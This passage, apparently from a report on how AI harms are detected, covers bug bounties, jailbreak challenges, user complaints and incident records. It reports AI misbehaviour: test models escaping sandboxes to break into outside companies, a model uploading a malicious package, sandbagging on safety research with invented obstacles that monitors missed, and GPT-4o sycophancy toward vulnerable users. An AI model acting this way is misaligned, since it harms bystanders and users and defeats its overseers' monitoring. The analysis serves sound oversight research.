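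Raising the reporting rate to 10% would cut the first figure from 5,000 to 500. A subtler fault that took 638 reports to detect, as in the mortgage simulation, would raise it to 63,800 at a reporting rate of 1%. Low rates are realistic, since most adverse drug reactions go unreported. The calculation also assumes that people report harm at once and that someone fixes the fault as soon as the reports reveal it. If patients took a month to notice the harm, a system harming 1,000 people a day would harm another 30,000 in the meantime.

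### Unequal and false reports

The limit β/b depends on b, which nobody can work out from the reports alone. If the clinic's older patients had a report-to-incidence ratio twice the average, the limit would be 1.75/2, or about 0.9, and they might be no worse off than anyone else. The test can also miss a real disparity, which is harder to notice. If the system harms a group twice as often as average but its members are half as likely to report each harm, the group's share of reports will match its share of the population.

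Ratios can differ greatly between groups even if everyone follows the same reporting rule. When every refused mortgage applicant reported, one group's ratio was still 2.3 times the average because its members' refusals were less likely to count as the harm in question.

Feedback on a real AI system was even more lopsided. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' comments on software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. At a large American hospital system, 470 physicians used the product for 50,123 appointments. They left written comments on 467 of those appointments, or 0.93%. Only 55 physicians commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments.

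The comments revealed real problems. After the researchers removed those unrelated to safety, 18.5% of the rest concerned medication, including misspelled drug names and wrong doses. But 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because a single sleep specialist commented so often. These comments show that the software made mistakes in sleep medicine, but not that it made more there than elsewhere. It is also hard to interpret why the other 415 physicians didn't comment, since a doctor who spots an error can correct the note without telling anyone.

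People can also send false reports on purpose. The statistical guarantee covers only a group's share of the reports, not their truth. The basic version of the test also assumes that reports arrive independently, so 50 people who agree to complain together could set off an alarm meant for 50 separate experiences. Dai, Raji and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with bad ratings, as a warning. An administrator could verify a sample of reports, which would also make lying riskier, as in Lupia and McCubbins's model.

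### When the user population is unknown

The test requires the administrator to know each group's share of the affected population. Governments count vaccinations, and U.S. law requires mortgage lenders to disclose data about their applicants. Nobody publishes comparable figures for most AI systems. A charity collecting complaints about a chatbot would not know what share of the chatbot's users were over 70, and the developer might not know either.

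One alternative is to compare reports with earlier reports. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did this with 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Software sorted the posts into topics, and a test designed for continuous checking looked for those becoming more common. The test could have raised an alert about people using ChatGPT for therapy as early as October 29, 2024, about five months after such posts began to rise.

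The alert depended on choices that were easier to make in hindsight. The researchers picked the therapy topic by hand. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off alerts at about the same time, and it is unclear whether anyone would have thought them important. When the researchers used the topics the software had identified in early 2023, the test never raised an alert about therapy.

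A rise in posts also doesn't show how many people are affected, partly because Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated. Without usage data, outsiders can't tell whether more people were turning to ChatGPT for therapy or more of them thought it worth posting about. About 20% of the posts about therapy alone were also personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact.

### Harms that nobody recognizes

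All these methods need somebody to notice a harm and connect it to the system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. The record must reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If each of these six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, fewer than 2% of all harms would reach the database.

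The framework gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, nobody has the money to pursue a case, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Aggregating reports would help if the applicants complained, but they may have no reason to think their postcode mattered.

Gradual harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion by one rarely produces a single event to report. Third parties, such as journalists or regulators, reported every incident, and no report included a child's own account.

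For harms like these, q may be close to zero, in which case a system can harm almost any number of people before anyone raises an alarm. A patient who has always waited three months for a follow-up visit may not know that the doctor asked for one in six weeks. The clinic's records would show the difference, but someone would have to compare the appointment dates with the doctors' instructions without waiting for a complaint.

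## What bug bounties and external red-teaming have found

Someone paid to test a clinic's scheduling system might find a fault that no patient had recognized. Bug bounties and external red-teaming have uncovered some serious flaws this way, mostly of the kinds developers asked testers to look for.

### How a report moves through a bounty

A bounty starts with its scope, the published list of flaws the company will pay for. A researcher who finds one submits a description, often through a bounty firm such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Staff then triage the report, deciding whether it is in scope, how serious it is and who should handle it. They repeat the researcher's steps to see whether they get the same result. If they do, the company pays the researcher and works on a fix, and the two sides agree on when to publish.

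In its 2025 policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities, OpenAI aims to acknowledge each report within three business days. It asks the reporter to keep the details private until it has fixed the problem or sufficiently reduced the risk, but it sets no deadline for doing either. The policy does not cover jailbreaks or false statements by a model, which OpenAI wants people to report elsewhere.

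The severity of a report can be harder to judge when it concerns an AI model rather than ordinary software, because the industry has no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic has drafted one, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 whatever its other features. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. A scale like this can't rate faults that give attackers nothing, such as a scheduling fault that delays treatment.

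### What the companies pay for

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to send problems with a model's behavior through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company said investigating these problems took too much specialist research. In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems. The table compares this newer bounty with three other programs.

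| Program | Who can enter | What earns a reward | What does not | Top reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Any researcher | Hijacked or harmful AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks and most other breaches of content rules | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Approved applicants | One jailbreak that defeats a whole set of biosafety tests | Other kinds of flaw | $50,000 |
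| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Invited or approved people with relevant experience | A new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | Other kinds of flaw | $35,000 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Any researcher | Harmful actions by a hijacked AI system, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | Jailbreaks and false statements | $30,000 |

OpenAI limits its bounties to $7,500, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's $30,000 reward is for outstanding reports. SecurityWeek puts Google's highest standard reward at $20,000, for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products.

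The details of Anthropic's program come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticizes all three companies' programs as too narrow. Some of its information about OpenAI is out of date or differs from the company's own account. It dates the safety bounty to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced the launch. It describes a three-month biology bounty with a top prize of $25,000, but in July 2026 OpenAI made this bounty ongoing and doubled the top prize.

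The post also objects that OpenAI requires a flaw to occur at least half the time, but OpenAI's announcement applies that rule to only one category, in which text planted by an outsider takes over a user's AI agent. Even there, the rule excludes some dangerous flaws. Planted text that took over one agent in ten would not qualify, though it would take over 1,000 agents if 10,000 read it. The program's detailed rules, as the post quotes them, leave some room for less reliable attacks with serious effects if the researcher proves that the result was not a fluke.

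OpenAI's biology program and Anthropic's jailbreak program both require testers to sign nondisclosure agreements. This secrecy makes sense because a working jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether either company rejected valid reports.

Both OpenAI and Google leave most objectionable content out of their public programs. Google said a bounty was the wrong format for such problems, in a statement quoted in Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* suggests this is because a security loophole needs a fix, while a risk of abuse is often inherent in a feature the company wants to keep. A bounty works best when both sides can tell that the company has fixed the flaw, which is often unclear when the flaw is a model's general tendency.

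The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared seven companies in 2025 and found that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bug bounty. Meta's bounty covered only privacy and security.

### Hours, findings and payments

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the most detailed results, from two tests of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to find a universal jailbreak, one that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the prize of up to $15,000. But this version of the filters blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic improved them and invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week in February 2025.

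This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Four of them got past all eight questions, all in the last two of the seven days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another came close. It paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour worked by all participants.

These results do not show that the first version was safer. If people in the first test had found universal jailbreaks at random at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would have been e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%. The comparison is rough because people differ in skill and the questions were not the same. The public challenge also had an automatic grader that told participants immediately whether an answer counted, which a real attacker would not have. Even so, when successes are this rare, thousands of hours without one are weak evidence that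 a system is secure.

Companies have published less about their other programs. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI rewarded researchers for 14 vulnerabilities in about the first day of its 2023 bounty. The average reward was $1,287.50, though most researchers got only $200 to $300. DIGIT reported that by the spring of 2026 OpenAI had rewarded 417 findings through the security program, and two through the new safety program in its first few days. According to the forum post, the safety total had reached six by June, with a recent average reward of $250. Google had paid more than $430,000 in about two years for reports about its AI products.

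Six awards could mean that OpenAI's products have few qualifying flaws, that few people looked for them, or that OpenAI rejected most reports. The first explanation is the most likely according to the forum post, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how many people looked and how many reports OpenAI rejected. Higher rewards for security flaws may also draw researchers away from the safety program. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum security payment to $172,000 including bonuses, about 23 times the safety program's original limit (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

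### The wait for a fix

There is little public information about how long AI companies take to fix what bounty hunters report. In one recent case, researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. The researchers said in November 2026 that the five flaws they had made public had fixes, while many of those they had reported privately did not (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). Publicity may have sped up the fixes, or the researchers may have waited for the fixes before going public.

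Security researchers often tell a company that they will publish a flaw after a set number of days, which limits the wait for a fix. Anthropic does this when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. A deadline may be less useful for a model's behavior, which can take much longer to change. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term remedy, and publishing one of those would help attackers without helping defenders.

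AI has also slowed triage by making reports easy to write. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that technology companies complain of a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated reports, and that Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software by October 2026. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its program into a public and a private one.

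Lupia and McCubbins's model would predict this. A detailed technical report used to be some evidence of its author's effort. Now that software can write one in seconds, recipients have to rely more on verification or on the reporter's reputation. Under its new security rewards, OpenAI pays extra for reports that reliably demonstrate the flaw and to researchers who have reached higher tiers of its loyalty program. Such measures save triage staff time but make it harder for newcomers to get attention.

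### From public contests to selected testers

Some earlier exercises looked for a wider range of harms. In 2021 Twitter held a contest to find bias in software it had used to crop photographs, after users complained that it favored white faces. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the software favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant showed that it favored Latin script over Arabic. The contest covered harm to bystanders, because the people in the photographs had not chosen the software and might not have used Twitter.

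At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, more than 2,000 people tested language models from eight companies. The organizers brought in community college students as well as hackers, and the tasks included finding bias and misinformation. Each session lasted 50 minutes, which is long enough to get a false answer out of a chatbot but too short to learn what happens to people who rely on it for months.

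OpenAI created its Red Teaming Network in the same year. It recruited experts from many fields and paid them for their time, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year for some members. In late 2024 it also let safety researchers apply for early access to new models, though the Future of Life Institute notes that it announced no payments for these researchers.

Specialist organizations have since taken on more of the testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Few members of the public could run such tests, and the possible harms are severe enough to justify the attention. These harms are very different from those the Twitter contest examined.

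### Can paid searchers stand in for affected people?

The best reason to think so is that a skilled tester can run experiments that an affected person cannot. A tester with access to the scheduling system could enter the same patient twice, once for a follow-up visit and once as a new patient, and compare the dates. Repeating this with a few hundred invented patients would expose the system's preference for new patients before it delayed anyone's treatment.

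Outside testers also have less reason than the developer's staff to hope that a product is ready for release, and they sometimes find security flaws that the company has missed. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

A bounty could even help with errors that benefit the user, which Prendergast's model predicts nobody will report. A company could offer rewards for examples of undeserved praise or mistaken approvals.

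However, none of the programs in the table lists such errors, and this is the main objection to treating bounty hunters as a constituency. Bounty hunters have to accept the developer's definition of harm, whereas an affected group decides for itself what counts. Setting the scope is a form of deck-stacking because it determines in advance whose problems anyone will look for.

OpenAI's safety bounty may cover some harm to bystanders. It covers harmful actions by the company's AI agents outside the listed categories if the harm is plausible and material, which might include a delay to a patient. The program also considers flaws outside its main categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite remedy. The clinic's fault would probably fail that test, because patients are not users and the remedy might be to retrain the model. A researcher would therefore be taking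 a large risk by spending a month on it.

The researcher also might not see the fault without the clinic's instructions, patient records and appointment rules, which are private. Rare faults are hard to find too. If the system misplaces an appointment in 2% of schedules, a tester who runs it 50 times has only a 64% chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If thousands of clinics used the system, the same fault would affect patients every day.

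Bug bounties also limit who can take part, though less than they used to. Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems before offering up to $15,000 in 2024 for jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released. In 2025 it raised the reward to $25,000 and began with people who had taken part the year before. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*, Anthropic opened its bug bounty to the public in May 2026. The company also has a HackerOne program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. However, the model's safety filters can hinder researchers, because Anthropic intends them to block bug-bounty work, which looks much like a real attack.

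The forum post recommends advertising bounties inside the chatbots themselves, publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, and giving people without credentials a way to qualify. These changes would let more people take part, and some might report harms they had experienced. Developers would still decide which of those reports to pay for.

### Legal protection and shared reports

Some researchers would look for flaws without payment if they did not fear the consequences. A developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which are ordinary ways to study a system from outside. Someone who tests a chatbot thousands of times to measure bias could face legal action for breaking those terms.

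*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a legal safe harbor for outside researchers who test AI systems. Its 34 authors include people from AI developers, bounty companies, universities and advocacy groups. Longpre and Appel summarize the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Under the proposal, a developer would publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken them. Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports and to widen their bounties beyond security to safety and trustworthiness.

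In the proposed standard report, a researcher would describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it, name the policy it violated, and estimate how often the bad output appeared. That estimate would be a better guide than a fixed 50% rule because the recipient could weigh the flaw's frequency against its seriousness.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need it, including the model's developer, companies whose products use the model and, after a delay, the public. Models from different companies often share flaws, so one report could lead to several repairs. The center could also negotiate how long a sensitive flaw should stay secret. It would especially help people who do not know which company's model is behind a product, including most of the clinic's patients. A year later, though, the FLARE-AI comparison found that recipients still did not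 share reports by default.

A developer's safe harbor protects people who are already able to investigate, but it does not give them access to a clinic's records or pay for their time. It also does not bind other companies whose systems they may need to test. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires researchers who test connections to outside services to follow those services' terms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

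In late 2026 two developers began giving selected outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. The team's six members received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope.

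These evaluators actively look for problems, as a police patrol does, and they can inspect systems that users never see. In an earlier project, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor and secure AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities.

External evaluators can also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

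Readers have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot check the missing evidence. Redactions mattered much less in a pilot study of four developers earlier in the year, where METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with the exceptions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

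Whether this counts as a police patrol also depends on who the principal is. If the developer is the principal and its AI system is the agent, the developer has appointed inspectors in the usual way. If the public is the principal and the developer is the agent, the developer has chosen its own inspectors and can edit what they publish. OpenAI, too, can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

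METR's published assessments have focused on catastrophic risks, such as AI agents acting outside their developers' control. Inspectors with similar access could examine how a model ranks patients or judges loan applicants, but only if the developer included this in the scope of the inspection. The patients and applicants have no say in that scope.

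## What users of deployed systems noticed, and how quickly

Users can complain about anything an AI system does, whether or not the developer has asked about it. Their complaints have led to some quick corrections, mostly of faults that were easy to see and share. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an absurdly flattering version of ChatGPT about five days after its release began, but took more than four months to replace a version with a milder form of the same fault.

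### The GPT-4o update

An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing the update. It finished the next day.
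- Users started complaining right away, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), an investigation for The New York Times.
- By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that day that recent updates had made the model annoying and too flattering, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
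- On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. A few of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that this one felt slightly off. According to the company, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

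OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. It trusted the results of a trial in which a small number of users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

User ratings also helped cause the fault. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Few people press thumbs-down on a compliment, so the ratings were one-sided in the way Prendergast's model describes.

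The ratings and the trial measured what users liked on average. If 60% of users prefer a new version and one in 1,000 is seriously harmed by it, a trial that counts preferences will record a success. The public complaints came from people unhappy enough to write something, who could show others their conversations.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some of what users posted. ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When one user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it said it was proud of them. Other users were testing the model on purpose, such as one who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. Anyone with an account could check the complaints within minutes by asking a similar question.

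The correction was only partial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* reports that users had already complained about that March 27 update in Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. Restoring an older version would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

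The March and April versions had the same fault, largely the same users and the same ways to complain, so these don't explain the difference in speed. The April version was more extreme, and one screenshot was enough to show the fault. People may also notice a sudden change in a chatbot's manner more readily than a gradual one. But OpenAI had a reason to keep the March version, so the two cases differed in more than visibility.

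Restoring an older model also did not correct the advice people had already received. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed those users, and notes that the company did not have its fixes independently verified.

### Delusions and self-harm

Harms that developed in long private conversations took much longer to become known. Most of this timeline comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

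- In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI employees worried about emotionally vulnerable people who were using its technology through Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions. One employee tested questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that the technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.
- In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into it. The same month, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had had a "delusional breakdown," according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.
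- In April 2025, a California teenager named Adam Raine took his own life. He had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March.
- In August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI, which acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. GPT-5, released that month, pushed back more against delusional thinking.
- In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again to recognize users in distress.

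OpenAI took about five months after the emails to make a safer model the default, even though the first reports went straight to its chief executive. The company could not tell how common such conversations were because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not for these conversations.

The people affected were also unlikely to report a problem. The emails to Altman were enthusiastic, and someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the mysteries of the universe has no reason to complain. Relatives may have to be the ones who notice that something is wrong. In the cases above, a mother wrote to the regulator and a teenager's parents went to court.

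After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died.

Neither figure shows how many people the chatbot harmed, because many of the 560,000 might have had symptoms without ChatGPT, and the reporters were looking for cases rather than estimating a total. OpenAI could get the larger figure only by inspecting its own records, and it could probably have done a similar inspection before the emails arrived.

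#### From complaints to lawsuits

OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits when the Times published its investigation in November 2025. By December 1, 2026, a San Francisco judge was coordinating 33 lawsuits against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The state of Florida also sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14, as Bernard and Hendrix describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful.

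The family in the Focal News report got to court almost six months after their son's death. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to the family's lawsuit, he had begun expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March. His family had thought the chatbot was safe. Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and the family heard nothing for three months. His father then found American lawyers, who filed the case in October.

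OpenAI is contesting the coordinated cases, partly by arguing that ChatGPT is a service and so is not covered by product liability law. If the Habib family's account is correct, ChatGPT was still mishandling some conversations about suicide months after the 2025 changes.

Lawsuits leave out most lesser harms, because few people will sue without a serious injury and a lawyer willing to take the case. Their advantage is that the company has to answer them, whereas it can ignore a post on Reddit.

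### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users objected to the correction. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, they said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers return to GPT-4o.

In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be a friend again. Customers could now choose its personality, including a "friendly" one. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, and users protested again.

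McCubbins and colleagues argued that a new policy attracts supporters who will defend it, and GPT-4o had attracted such supporters in little more than a year. They had an advantage over the people the model might harm, because they knew at once what they had lost and could find one another online. If a more cautious model keeps someone from developing a delusion, that person doesn't know it and so has no reason to write in to support the change.

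The protesters' loss was real, and OpenAI had good reason to listen to them. But the number of messages for and against GPT-4o is weak evidence of whether the model did more good than harm.

### When the people harmed were not users

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose it was. It contained the attack, went to the police and published an account on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

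Safety filters hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the breach. Tom's Hardware reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyze the attack logs because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

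OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In each, the company had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The table includes a fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed in September.

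| Models under test | Date of intrusion | Who noticed first | When victims learned the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | Around July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's, at three organizations | From April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | July 27, for the two it had reached |
| Anthropic's, in a fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | By September |

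The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents. In the most serious of the first three, Claude had gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The evidence was in Anthropic's records, but the company reviewed them only after another developer's disclosure. Disclosure by one company can thus prompt another to look for incidents of its own.

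Anthropic's first review, which covered 141,006 test runs, also missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the January incident. Anthropic came across the set while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

Explaining the intrusions took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. In September, after experiments with altered transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. A victim could have reported the break-in without being able to discover these causes.

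In one incident, an automated check outside the AI company worked fastest. Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it.

Other testers and developers found similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident on August 4 in which Claude took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. Meta and Google also confirmed that models being tested had entered outside companies' systems.

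Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards it adds to released products, so its cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary use leads to intrusions. They do show that a victim may not be able to identify the AI system responsible, or even notice that anything happened. Public officials have begun to raise such harms. The eight states' lawsuits cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa's includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

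People who are not users can complain more easily when the harm is public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, so they appeared nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, where the people pictured could see them. Many of those people would never have known about the images if Grok had sent them only to the users who asked for them. After an outcry, xAI, Grok's developer, restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. On January 14, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

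In other cases, users want the harmful help a chatbot gives them, so they have good reason not to report it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports that James Gates sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him.

### Failures that monitors miss

People sometimes notice failures that automated monitors miss, even inside an AI company. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. Employees had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but the company's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

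*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People were the first to report 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. In other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the 38.3% figure as a sign of gaps in automated monitoring. It also argues that some harms with diffuse effects can become known only if the people affected report them. The Microsoft study supports the first claim much better than the second, because the 38.3% combines incidents reported by customers with those reported by Microsoft's own engineers.

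Most of the failures were also technical. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, 49.8% involved slow or failing service and 35.7% involved failed deployments, such as a customized model that would not start. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a model that otherwise seemed to work, including faults in content filters. Users often reported this last kind, but a bad answer is very different from a delusion that develops over weeks.

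The gap between AI and other services may narrow as monitoring improves. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The AI services also had less varied monitoring, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 in other services.

Human reports about the AI services were less likely to be false alarms than automated alerts (about 6.6% compared with 11.0%), but they were harder to act on. Staff took longer to deal with them and had to pass 14.3% to a different team, compared with 9.3% of the alerts. Automated alerts often include a link to repair instructions, while a customer who reports a strange answer may not know whether the cause is a faulty chip, a wrong setting or a bug, so engineers have to find out.

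The study also leaves out failures that both people and monitors missed, so the 38.3% is a share of detected incidents only.

### Everyday auditing

Users sometimes investigate a fault together, a practice that Shen and colleagues named "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. Dai and colleagues find a similar pattern in the posts about GPT-4o, where users drew on their own knowledge and experience to spot problems that the developer's tests had missed. Before Twitter held its contest on photo cropping, users had tested the cropping software with their own pictures, and their findings led Twitter to change how it used the software.

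DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, collected 96 documented cases of people responding to harm from algorithms. In some cases, people put pressure on the organization responsible. After students in Britain protested in 2020 against exam grades assigned by an algorithm, the authorities replaced those grades with teachers' grades. The students were well placed to act as a group because they received their results at the same time, and many could compare them with what their teachers had expected.

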